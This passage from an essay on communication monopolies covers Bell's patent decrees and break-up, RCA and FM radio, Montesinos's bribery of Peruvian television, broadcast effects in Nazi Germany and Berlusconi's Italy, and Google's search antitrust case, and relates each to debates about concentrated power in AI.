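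Almost none of the increase came from telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. A manufacturer could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but the main buyers were Bell's own local companies, and they bought from Western Electric. Bell did not compete in other industries, and the decree stopped it from entering them, so a new company there could use Bell's patents and sell what it made. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to get started. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

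A common objection to this evidence, found on the economist Arnold Kling's website, is that cancelling almost any large set of patents will help other inventors for a while, but companies fund the original research because they expect patents. Bell's own patenting stayed close to what its earlier share would have predicted, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. But regulators let Bell charge enough to earn a set return, so it had little reason to cut research when it lost its patents. An unregulated company might have reacted differently.

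### The break-up of 1984

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, when the Bell System had a million employees, about 1.1% of the American workforce. It accused Bell of using its local networks to keep out competing long-distance companies and equipment makers. The Defense Department again pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to give way. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies.

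When the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984, seven regional companies took over the local networks. They had to give all long-distance carriers equal access and could not manufacture equipment. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% compared with similar technologies (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but the number of its most important inventions did not fall. The share of equipment that Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric dropped from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Free patents had failed to increase telephone innovation in 1956, but it rose once outsiders could reach the customers.

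Some of the separated companies later merged. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, agreed to buy AT&T itself for $16 billion. IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* treats the deal as the end of the old company.

Bell's control of the telephone let it set prices within regulatory limits, decide what customers could attach to their lines, and delay inventions it disliked. Bell could not choose what callers said, and as a common carrier it had a legal duty to treat customers and their messages alike. It also needed a million employees at its height, so it is not a precedent for the power without workers that Hadshar fears.

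### Wu's Cycle and its critics

Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010) is the main historical statement of the continuity view. It describes a "Cycle" in which an information industry begins open to many competitors, becomes a closed empire, and eventually comes under attack and opens again. Wu finds this pattern in the telephone, film and broadcasting industries. The telephone fits only roughly, because Bell's patents kept competitors out at the start and open competition came later.

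Starr's review for The American Prospect attacked the theory on several grounds:

- Wu offers no mechanism that would make industries swing back and forth. He attributes the Cycle in different places to human history in general, to capitalism, and to something special about information.
- His evidence comes from the United States in the twentieth century. Book publishing, for example, does not follow the pattern.
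- "Open" and "closed" change their meaning from chapter to chapter. Wu describes a second closing of the film industry in the 1980s, but it brought no censorship like that of the 1930s.
- The rules for a network can matter more to free speech than the number of companies. The early American Post Office was a monopoly, and it helped newspapers of every opinion to circulate.

The last objection matters for AI because it suggests that a few developers bound by strict equal-treatment rules might be less dangerous than the market structure implies. English printing under the Stationers' Company is also hard to fit into the Cycle, because a charter closed the trade and the lapse of a statute opened it.

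Another critic, Scott Woolley, argued in his Fortune review of the book that digital technology had broken the Cycle. Wu (2010), in *The end of Internet history?*, agreed that the internet might be different, because its design separates the transport of data from the services that use it. He added that venture capitalists now funded challengers, whereas in the 1910s the banker J.P. Morgan had starved Bell's rivals of credit, and that Americans had grown more suspicious of large institutions. But he thought that network effects and economies of scale remained, as did the advantage of an established company in a business where starting is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. He also expected people with power to keep trying to hold on to it.

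This reply supplies some of the mechanism that Starr asked for a year later. Economies of scale explain why an industry closes, and they apply to frontier AI at least as well as to search engines, but they do not explain the other half of the Cycle, in which the industry opens again. Bell lost its first monopoly because its patents expired, and its second because government lawyers persisted against pressure from other officials.

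In *The Age of Extraction* (2025), Wu argues that technology platforms first helped small businesses reach customers, then used their position to take a growing share of the proceeds. He proposes breaking up the largest companies, restricting the businesses they may enter and regulating some of them like utilities. He cites Bell as one precedent, because regulators forced it to open its telephone lines and online services then grew up on them. In the Columbia Magazine interview *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, he warns that companies will use emotional attachment to AI to keep customers from leaving. He remains hopeful because concentrated power has provoked a reaction before, as in the Progressive Era and the New Deal.

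In *Is Antitrust Enough?*, Michael Eby (2026) doubts that the Bell precedent applies to today's large platforms. He observes that Bell's wires were the only route to its customers, whereas software and data can be copied any number of times. If a court makes Google share its data with competitors, he argues, more companies will exploit the same users. Eby also argues that the US government has reasons to protect large platforms because it finds them useful for surveillance and sanctions. The Defense Department's two interventions on Bell's behalf support this argument, although the second one failed.

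### Could compulsory licensing work for AI models?

Bell's patents were already public documents, so the 1956 decree only had to remove the legal barrier to using them. The weights of a closed model are secret, so a court would have to make the developer hand them over. The recipient would get more than Bell's licensees did, because weights are a finished product rather than a design for one.

If the Bell case is a guide, new companies would benefit most in fields where the developer does not compete, such as specialised medical or engineering software. A direct competitor would also need a way to reach customers. Reaching them might be easier than it was for telephone makers in 1956, because a business can often switch from one AI model to another, but it would be hard if the developer also controlled the devices, cloud services or office software through which people use AI.

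Weights also lose their value faster than patents. The patents in the decree had an average of seven and a half years left, while a frontier model may have successors within months, so a one-time order to license weights would soon be out of date. A continuing duty to license each new model would give developers less reason to pay for training, unless they could charge a reasonable fee, as Bell could for patents issued after the decree.

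Much of the knowledge of how to train AI models is in unpublished experiments and the experience of staff. The Bell decree required the company to share technical information as well as patents, and a similar order could require an AI developer to document its methods. Researchers who change jobs also carry knowledge with them, as William Shockley did when he left Bell Labs to start a transistor company. But a company with perfect instructions would still need the money for a training run, so such an order would mostly help companies that are already rich.

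A mistake in licensing model weights would also be harder to correct. A court that regretted a patent licence could end it, forbid further use, and have factories and products inspected for violations, but it could not recall weights that a licensee had leaked.

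## How patents and licences controlled American radio

Radio was at first easier to enter than the telephone business because it needed no wires between houses. In 1912 American hobbyists could build receivers at home from wire and a crystal, and many built transmitters too. Federal law required a licence to transmit, but officials had little power to refuse one. By 1927, anyone selling radio sets had to deal with a few companies that shared the main patents, and broadcasters had to persuade a federal commission to assign them a frequency.

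### The Navy and the creation of RCA

The federal government helped close the industry because it wanted to keep British owners out. In 1919 a subsidiary of the British Marconi company handled almost all commercial wireless messages in the United States. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric (GE) machine that could send a continuous signal across the Atlantic. The company offered GE about $3 million for 24 transmitters and another $1 million towards development costs.

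*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, stopped the sale. In April 1919 they told GE's directors that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. Bullard also told one of the directors, Owen Young, that President Woodrow Wilson wanted a radio company under American control. Howeth cites no written order from Wilson. Wilson's part drew little scrutiny until 1929, after both he and Bullard had died.

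GE now had an expensive machine and no buyer. A naval officer helped GE's patent attorney draft a charter for a new company, in which the Navy promised to press Congress for a monopoly of long-distance radio. But the Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, wanted the government to own radio, and he put off signing a charter that seemed to create a private monopoly. GE went ahead without him. It bought the British shares in Marconi's American subsidiary and in October 1919 founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), whose directors had to be American citizens. Bullard attended board meetings for the government, but no charter bound RCA to serve the Navy's aims.

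### The patent pool

A radio set combined inventions that belonged to different companies. The most important was the vacuum tube, which detected and amplified weak signals. Lee de Forest's three-element tube improved on John Ambrose Fleming's two-element original, but nobody could legally make it without permission from the owners of both patents. During the First World War, the government let its suppliers use any patent they needed and left the owners to claim damages from the government later. That protection ended with the war, and in January 1920 the Navy urged GE and AT&T to settle the patent dispute.

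GE, RCA, AT&T and Westinghouse cross-licensed their radio patents, meaning they let one another use them. GE and RCA signed an agreement in 1919, AT&T joined in July 1920, and Westinghouse, GE's great rival, joined in June 1921. Westinghouse had strengthened its position by paying $335,000 for patents from two inventors, Michael Pupin and Edwin Armstrong. The magazine *Radio Broadcast* reported that RCA eventually controlled about 2,000 radio patents.

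The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) describes how the partners divided the business. Only GE and Westinghouse could make receivers, with 60 percent going to GE and 40 percent to Westinghouse, and only RCA could sell them. AT&T had the exclusive right to make and sell broadcasting transmitters. A newcomer who wanted to make receivers needed tubes, which RCA sold, and licences for the circuits that used them. For a transmitter, he needed AT&T. He could not seek a better offer from another partner, because each right belonged to a different part of the group. However, the agreements bound only the companies that signed them, and some manufacturers ignored the patents and risked lawsuits.

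The Navy had helped to create RCA's monopoly to keep foreigners out, and had expected RCA to license reputable manufacturers freely. But it found that it could not control how RCA treated Americans. RCA refused to sell tubes to competing wireless companies, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that several people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio equipment, and Young asked him to be patient. RCA first let competing ship stations use its tubes in 1922, and said in its house magazine that it had done so for humanitarian reasons.

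Nobody had planned for broadcasting to the public. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, far more than RCA's partners could supply, and many small companies began making sets. RCA sued manufacturers that sold sets with empty sockets, which customers could fill with tubes meant for amateurs. It also made dealers return a burnt-out tube for every new one. These tactics angered the public, and Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. TIME's *Radio Monopoly?* reported that the commission accused the companies of trying to prolong their control beyond the life of their patents. GE's president, Gerard Swope, replied that GE had acted to free American radio from foreign control (*A Short History of Radio*).

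The trade commission dropped its complaint in 1928. By then RCA had begun to license its competitors, so outsiders could build radios, but most had to pay RCA to do so. TIME counted 34 receiver makers and 14 tube makers that paid RCA royalties. The licences also required receiver makers to use RCA tubes, until the courts ruled that this broke antitrust law.

### The Radio Act of 1927

Broadcasters also needed a frequency. If two stations within range of each other use the same one, listeners may hear neither clearly. The band for ordinary AM radio later ran from 550 to 1,600 kilohertz, and each station occupied 10 kilohertz, so the country had only about 105 channels. Distant stations could share a channel, but an unwanted signal could spoil reception even at one-twentieth the strength of the wanted one.

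The economist Thomas Hazlett disputes the usual explanation for federal control, which is that stations were drowning one another out. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his argument, the Commerce Department was already protecting stations' rights to their frequencies in the early 1920s, and there was little interference. In this account, widespread interference began in 1926, when Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover stopped enforcing those rights after a court decision. If Hazlett is right, preventing interference required some system of rights, but not the particular one that Congress chose.

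The *United States Radio Act of 1927* banned anyone from transmitting without a federal licence. A licence let a broadcaster use a channel for up to three years at a time, but not own it. A new Federal Radio Commission decided whether each licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act also barred any company from broadcasting if a court later found it guilty of monopolising radio.

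RCA had founded the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) in 1926 and bought AT&T's network, a group of stations that broadcast the same programmes, sent to them over AT&T's long-distance lines. NBC's outlets grew from 19 in November 1926, or 2.6% of all licensed stations, to 85 at the end of 1933, or 14.6%. These percentages imply that the total number of stations fell from about 730 to about 580. By the end of 1940, NBC had 214 outlets and its annual sales of airtime had reached $42 million.

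Licensing helped the networks because a rival could not freely build new stations to replace those that had signed with NBC. The Federal Radio Commission also judged applicants by technical standards. Educators asked it for special consideration in the late 1920s, but its criteria gave educational stations no more weight than commercial ones. The three-year limit on licences did not make broadcasting easy to enter. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934*, most newcomers buy existing stations, and since 1996 regulators have been able to consider a challenger for a licence only after finding the current holder unqualified to renew it.

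### The BBC's monopoly

Britain left radio manufacturing more open than the United States did, but closed broadcasting more completely. Scott explains in *Patents, Antitrust, and the Evolution of the Early British and American Radio Equipment Industries* that Marconi sold set makers a general licence to all its patents for a royalty, whereas RCA first tried to market every American set itself. Only the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) could broadcast in Britain. Wireless manufacturers had founded it as a company in 1922, and in 1927 it became a public corporation whose governors the government appointed. Listeners paid for it through a compulsory licence fee.

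Commercial television began in Britain in 1955 and legal commercial radio in 1973, after pirate stations on ships had shown in the 1960s that people would listen. Parliament could end the BBC's monopoly by licensing a competitor. In the United States, private companies held the patents and networks, so the government had to sue them or change the rules of an existing market.

### Armstrong and FM

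An AM station adds sound to a radio wave by varying the wave's strength. Lightning and electric motors also produce bursts of varying strength, which an AM receiver plays as static. Frequency modulation (FM) keeps the strength constant and varies the frequency, so a receiver can remove changes in strength without losing the sound. Narrow channels reduced static on AM, so earlier experimenters had tried FM in narrow channels too, and had found it unsuitable for broadcasting. In 1932 Armstrong, by then one of the most successful inventors in radio, discovered that static on FM fell sharply if he made the channel much wider.

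His FM channels were 200 kHz wide, twenty times the width of an AM channel. They carried music more faithfully, and another station on the same frequency disturbed reception only if its signal was at least half as strong as the one the listener wanted. Slotten (1996), in *Rainbow in the Sky*, adds that some of FM's advantages came from the high frequencies it used, and that AM stations would have had the same advantages if regulators had let them broadcast at those frequencies.

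RCA helped Armstrong, its largest individual shareholder, to test the system from late 1933. In 1935 it asked him to remove his equipment from its station in the Empire State Building to make room for television experiments. He accepted RCA's right to invest in television, but accused it of disparaging FM and misleading regulators. The FCC, which had replaced the radio commission in 1934, reported in January 1936 that stations at such high frequencies would reach only two to ten miles, although Armstrong's tests had reached more than eighty. A few weeks later the FCC's chief engineer, Charles Jolliffe, took a job at RCA.

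FM did better under James Lawrence Fly, who became FCC chairman in 1939 and saw FM as a way to limit the power of RCA and NBC. Armstrong gave the FCC confidential RCA engineering reports on FM that the company had not presented in 1936, and they helped persuade Fly. The FCC gave FM forty channels between 42 and 50 megahertz (MHz), and commercial broadcasting began in January 1941. When the United States entered the war that December, the FCC had authorised 67 commercial stations, and the public owned roughly 500,000 receivers.

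### Why the FCC moved FM

On 27 June 1945 the FCC moved FM to a band starting at 88 MHz, which made existing transmitters and receivers obsolete. The FCC said the move would reduce interference from distant stations. Charged layers of the upper atmosphere can reflect a signal back to the ground more than a thousand miles from its source, especially when there are many sunspots, but this is less of a problem at higher frequencies. An industry panel had considered this problem in 1944 and voted 17 to 3 to keep FM where it was, on the advice of J. Howard Dellinger, a leading government expert.

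The FCC relied on another engineer, Kenneth Norton, who used wartime measurements from Hawaii to argue that a layer of the atmosphere over the equator would reflect South American signals into the United States. Armstrong found a mistake in the geometry. A single reflection could carry a signal at most 2,200 miles, but the equator is about 3,000 miles from eastern American cities. The signal would need at least one more reflection, within about 1,000 miles of Washington, where measurements gave no sign that the same layer reflected signals above 40 MHz. Norton admitted the mistake but still predicted serious interference at the next sunspot peak.

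Armstrong believed that the AM networks and the television industry had arranged the move to cripple FM. *Armstrong's Fight for FM Broadcasting* (Erickson, 1973) presents the story as collaboration between the FCC and the broadcasting lobby. Some circumstances look suspicious. The FCC gave part of FM's old band to television. Paul Porter, the FCC's chairman at the time, had worked for the network CBS, and his successor resigned after a year to become a vice president of NBC.

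Slotten's archival research points to a different explanation. RCA and NBC opposed the move, as TIME's *Radio* column reported at the time. CBS was its main supporter. CBS also wanted to move television to much higher frequencies, where its planned colour system would have more room. Moving television would have disrupted the system in which RCA had invested. Fly and other commissioners at first favoured the FM move because it would give FM space to grow, and FM received at least ninety channels when the industry had asked for 75. Armstrong himself had said in 1937 that interference would be much less of a problem at 100 MHz than at 40.

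In Slotten's account, the FCC considered the cost to manufacturers and the public as well as the engineering, but presented its decision as purely technical because Congress had attacked its activism for years. RCA's opposition is strong evidence against the simplest version of the conspiracy theory. The accusations about the 1930s are harder to judge because the relevant RCA records have apparently not survived. Radio World reports that another historian, Gary Frost, also rejects the claim that RCA did everything it could to kill FM.

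### How long FM was delayed

The FCC let stations use both the old and new FM bands during a changeover that lasted until January 1949, according to We Are Broadcasters. Converters for old receivers cost about $10, but TIME's *Radio* column reported fears that the move would set FM back by one to five years. Armstrong later put the delay at more than two years.

He also sued RCA in 1948, after it refused to pay him royalties on his patents. American patents then lasted 17 years, so his main FM patents expired in 1950, before the case ended. He killed himself in 1954, and his widow settled with RCA at the end of that year for about $1 million.

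In 1940 Armstrong predicted that FM would replace AM within five years, but its share of the American audience did not overtake AM's until after 1979. The band move explains only a small part of this delay. Television drew money and attention away from FM in the 1950s, and other FCC decisions also affected it. British listeners also took up FM more slowly than engineers expected, even though the BBC had no private competitor to suppress.

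### A lock-in with limits

Among media before the internet, American radio provides the strongest evidence that lock-in can affect who builds the technology as well as who distributes programmes. A newcomer needed patents to make the equipment, a licence to transmit, and outlets and long-distance lines to reach the whole country. Armstrong had a better system, his own patents, and support from large manufacturers including GE, but he still depended on regulators for channels. Zuckerman contrasts frontier AI with Facebook, which students could build in a dorm, but Facebook is an unusually open medium to use as the precedent, and AI looks less new when compared with RCA.

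RCA dominated radio largely through patents and licences, which gave it influence over who could make equipment, who could perform and which new technologies were tried. It did so without enormous wealth. The Federal Communications Commission noted in 1941 that RCA's assets barely exceeded $100 million, when many second-rank railways, banks and utilities had two or three times as much. NBC managed more than 350 artists and also hired performers, so it could be both agent and employer. But it still needed those performers, the owners of affiliated stations and a large staff of engineers.

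The legal rights behind this power were also easier to remove than a cost advantage would have been. Fleming's tube patent expired in November 1922, and de Forest began selling tubes legally, though RCA kept at least half of the market for almost another decade. The Justice Department sued the patent partners in 1930. They accepted a consent decree in 1932, but TIME's *Business* reported that they insisted they had broken no law. RCA had good reason to settle, because it could have lost its broadcasting licences under the 1927 Act if found guilty.

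The decree made GE and Westinghouse give up their shares in RCA, but it left RCA strong. RCA gained the right to manufacture transmitters, and NBC took over the programming of five GE and Westinghouse stations until 1940. Fly's rules on networks, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1943, forced NBC to sell one of its two networks, which became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC).

Cable television eventually avoided the shortage of frequencies by sending signals through wires, so one operator's channels did not use up frequencies another could broadcast on. It began in the late 1940s as a way to bring broadcasts to towns with poor reception, but FCC rules kept it from competing freely in large cities for years. It became a serious alternative to the big networks only from the late 1970s, half a century after the Radio Act.

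## What control of television gave Peru's government in the 1990s

RCA and the Bell System used their control of a medium mainly to make money and keep competitors out. In Peru, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bought control of television to keep a president in office. His receipts show what he paid for television and for everything else he needed.

Alberto Fujimori had no political experience when he won Peru's presidency in 1990. Annual inflation was over 7,000%, and the state was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. He put the National Intelligence Service under Montesinos, a former army officer who had later worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections resumed and he won again in 1995, but the constitution barred him from a third term. From 1998 Montesinos worked mainly to get him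 a third term anyway.

### The price of each check

Montesinos made the people he bribed sign receipts and sometimes contracts, and he had many of the meetings filmed. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records, along with testimony and interviews, to list the prices of bribes in the last three years of the regime. McMillan remarked in American RadioWorks' *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe* that Montesinos paid bribes to exercise power, whereas people usually think of bribes as a way to get rich. Montesinos also got rich, and investigators later traced more than $200 million to his overseas accounts.

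The films proved that the other person had taken the money, so anyone who betrayed Montesinos risked exposure too. They also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss a man with so much evidence against the government. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, so he probably also needed a record of whom he had paid and for what.

| Group | Usual monthly payment to each | Estimated monthly total |
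|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the larger ones | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had receipts for only about $100,000 a month and assumed typical payments for another 26 judges. The television figures are also uncertain, because the paper puts Channel 5's payments at about the same level as Channel 2's $500,000 a month but also lists a $9 million contract for Channel 5. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for a tenfold difference. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

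Montesinos paid Channel 2 to let him review each day's news before broadcast. The channel also agreed not to mention any candidate for president or Congress without his written approval. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week. No court would have enforced such a contract, so he paid in monthly instalments, which gave the owners a reason to keep to it. He said that he met the television executives every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news.

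Montesinos was willing to pay more in bribes to control television than to remove any other check on the government, so McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check. Montesinos and his associates seem to have agreed. At one of their meetings in 1999, a general said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

But a low bribe can also mean that the government had already weakened a check on its power in some other way. By 1997, 73% of Peru's judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. The army hardly appears in the list of bribes because Montesinos controlled promotions and could reward officers without cash. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy. The size of the bribes is therefore weak evidence of whether he could have managed without the army.

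### Why each channel could ask for so much

Television owners were richer than judges, so they would have wanted larger bribes. McMillan and Zoido doubt that wealth alone explains why the owners were paid more, because the channels were deep in debt and their owners needed cash. Their doubt is only partly convincing, since a few thousand dollars a month would have been useless to a company that owed millions.

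Their better explanation depends on how many people Montesinos had to buy. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He could ignore the remaining 52, and if one member asked for too much, he could approach another. He also needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges.

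Montesinos needed more than a majority of the television channels, because a single popular channel could broadcast a story that all the others had suppressed. Each owner could threaten to ruin the arrangement, no matter how many others Montesinos had already paid. This threat, which economists call holdup power, let an owner demand a share of what the whole arrangement was worth to Montesinos, while a congressman could get little more than the least he would accept.

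Television could also help citizens act together. A person who learns of a government crime may stay at home if he thinks nobody else knows, because protesting alone is dangerous and useless. When the news is on television, he knows that his neighbours have heard it too. Newspapers reached too few people to have the same effect. The largest serious paper, *El Comercio*, had about 600,000 readers in a country of 28 million, while 95% of households in Lima had a television.

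McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is the same for the judiciary. Their claim is that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the media was useful to him on its own, and more useful when he also controlled the courts. Controlling the courts without the media would have been of little use, though probably of some, because compliant judges also protected him from prosecution and helped him take over a channel.

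That channel was Channel 2, whose majority owner was Baruch Ivcher. In 1997 it reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a judge gave control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. His removal led to demonstrations in Lima, criticism from the Catholic bishops and a resolution in the US House of Representatives. This was the only channel Montesinos seized, and the reaction may explain why he preferred to pay owners.

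### The channel Montesinos did not buy

Montesinos left one independent television channel alone, a cable news service called Channel N. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers because most Peruvians could not afford the monthly fee. It belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, whose owners were financially secure and may have cared too much about the paper's reputation to take his money. He may also have thought the channel too small to matter. When the other channels ignored a press conference by an opposition presidential candidate, he boasted that it "never existed", but Channel N had broadcast it.

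In 2000 Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a video from his office that showed him paying $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, a congressman who had agreed to join Fujimori's party. Two opposition congressmen obtained the tape, and one played it at a press conference on 14 September, less than four months after Fujimori had won his third term. Montesinos told the owners of the bribed channels to play the story down and warned that they would fall with him. But Channel N showed the video repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels then broadcast it, perhaps because so many people had already seen or heard about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

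Channel N's impact depended on when it aired the video. Economic growth had fallen to an average of 1.2% a year, and people had protested in the streets after an election widely seen as rigged. The video was also much harder to deny than the accusations newspapers had printed for years.

A similar leak in Ukraine had a different result, which shows that one free outlet can make a crime public without bringing down the government responsible. In 2000 an opposition politician released secret recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. The recordings also included talk of getting rid of the journalist Georgy Gongadze, whose headless body was found in a forest. Kuchma controlled television and the newspapers, but transcripts appeared on the internet and thousands of people protested. He waited until the protests ended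 and stayed in power.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

Montesinos's payments show how much he valued television, but not how much it changed people's minds. To measure that, researchers need to compare people who received the broadcasts with similar people who did not. Comparing radio owners with everyone else would not work, because the owners may also have differed in income, education or politics.

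Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) dealt with this problem in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* by using the strength of the radio signal in each area, which depended on the terrain and on the power and position of the transmitters. Households could not choose any of these. If the Nazi vote grew differently in areas with a strong signal than in otherwise similar areas with a weak one, radio was the likely cause.

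Radio's effect on Nazi support reversed when the Nazis took control of it. Under the Weimar Republic, the government introduced pro-government political news, and Nazi support then grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government used radio to campaign for the election on 5 March, and radio increased the Nazi vote. It also helped the party recruit members while Hitler consolidated his dictatorship.

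Adena and colleagues also found that antisemitic broadcasts led ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities, especially in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts had the opposite effect from the one the Nazis intended. The propaganda was much better at strengthening prejudices that listeners already held than at creating new ones.

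Radio did not decide who governed Germany. The Weimar government's broadcasts slowed the Nazis' growth, but the Nazis still became the largest party in 1932. In March 1933 they controlled the radio and the police, and their opponents faced arrest and violence, yet they won only about 44% of the vote. Hitler then banned the other parties, which required police and officials who would carry out his orders.

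### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

Silvio Berlusconi built a television business in Italy long before he went into politics. Italian law banned private broadcasting until 1976 and then allowed it only locally. Berlusconi got around the limit by having local stations show the same programmes at the same time. Prosecutors challenged the practice in 1984, but the government of Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, issued a decree to protect it. Berlusconi's company, later called Mediaset, showed soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991.

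*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) examines whether these programmes later won Berlusconi votes. Mediaset's signal reached about half of the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990, so some towns had the channels several years before others. Berlusconi had bought most of the early transmitters from local stations and did not enter politics until late 1993, so he is unlikely to have chosen their locations to win elections.

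The towns with good reception were still richer on average than the others. To deal with this, the 2017 working paper by Durante, Pinotti and Tesei compares nearby towns using an equation that can be written in simplified form as

vote share = β × (actual signal) + γ × (signal with no hills in the way) + other local factors

The second term accounts for how close a town is to a powerful transmitter, so the first mostly captures the effect of hills that happen to block the signal to one town but not to its neighbour. The other factors include altitude, income, education, and the town's electoral district and local labour market. As a check, the working paper compares signal strength with votes from 1976 to 1992 and finds almost no relationship after accounting for geography.

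In the 1994 election, a signal one standard deviation stronger (the typical variation between towns) raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points. The standard error was 0.23, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was still about one point in 2008, more than twenty years after the difference in reception. It disappeared in 2013, when the towns with early reception instead gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a populist party led by a former comedian.

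The estimate covers only about three extra years of Mediaset. If each year added the same amount, the average Italian's five and a half years of viewing in the 1980s would have been worth about 1.5 points to Forza Italia. The working paper calculates that without this effect, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 directly elected seats it contested with its main rival in 1994, assuming the lost votes would have gone to that rival.

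The effect was much larger, close to ten points, among people who first received the channels before the age of ten or after 55. Those who had watched as children did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and were less interested in politics, and Forza Italia was especially popular among voters with these traits. The older viewers became attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced news that favoured Berlusconi.

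Durante and colleagues could not measure everything Berlusconi gained from owning Mediaset's channels. By 1991 nearly everyone in Italy could watch Mediaset's news, so a comparison between towns misses any effect it had on the whole country at once. Even with the channels, Berlusconi's coalition narrowly lost the elections of 1996 and 2006.

### The people that control of television did not replace

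Broadcasts changed votes in both Germany and Italy, so defenders of the distinctness view cannot claim that influence over public opinion is new with AI, even if AI proves more persuasive. But broadcasting did not let anyone govern without other people's cooperation. Fujimori's government needed judges to let him run again, members of Congress to give him a majority, officers to stay loyal and channel owners to keep quiet. Montesinos had to pay, promote or threaten each of them, and the system he built to do so gave his bookkeeper access to the tape that led to his downfall.

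Peru also supports the argument in Ammann's notes that losing one check makes the others easier to remove. A compliant judge helped the government take Channel 2, and compliant television left honest judges and politicians with few ways to reach the public. But Montesinos had no AI workforce to replace officials and soldiers, and each person he added to his payroll could also expose him.

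## Google Search, AI answers and control over what people read

Montesinos had to pay Peru's television channels one by one to keep a story off the air. A company that runs a dominant search engine needs no such deals with publishers, because it ranks their pages itself. Google now also puts an AI-written answer above many search results, so it is relevant to both the history of communication monopolies and the debate about AI.

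### How Google protected its lead in search

The US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results. He summarised these findings in his remedies decision a year later, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

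In 2020 Google received nearly 90% of American searches, and 95% of those on mobile devices. It paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, the one people use unless they choose another. It spent more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021, and paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022. About half of all American searches reached Google through contracts that shut out its rivals.

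The contracts also brought data to Google. Someone who types "US Open" probably wants golf results in June and tennis results in September, and a search engine can learn this from what people click on. Google's users enter nine times as many searches as the users of all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's main ranking models uses 13 months of clicks and searches, as much data as Microsoft's Bing collects in 17.5 years. In a week's sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

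Better results attract more users, more users attract advertisers, and the advertising revenue pays for the next default contracts. This cycle protects Google much as network effects protected the Bell System. Mehta found that Google used its position to raise advertising prices, often by 5 to 15% at a time, so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal movements in its auctions. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021.

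Google's lead differs from simple lock-in because its rivals mostly had a worse product. According to Mehta, the contracts kept their products worse by denying them the searches they needed to improve. The Allcott study, an economic study he discusses, gives reason to doubt how much the data mattered. It estimated that if Bing had Google's data on rare searches, its desktop click-through rate would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%, and its market share by roughly one percent. Mehta answered that Bing was already about as good as Google on desktop and might gain more on phones. If he is wrong about phones, habit and default settings explain more of Google's lead than data does, and sharing the data will do little to reduce that lead.

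### The remedies of September 2025

The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Mehta refused both requests. He found that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts, and that the browser would be hard to separate because it depended heavily on Google's other systems.

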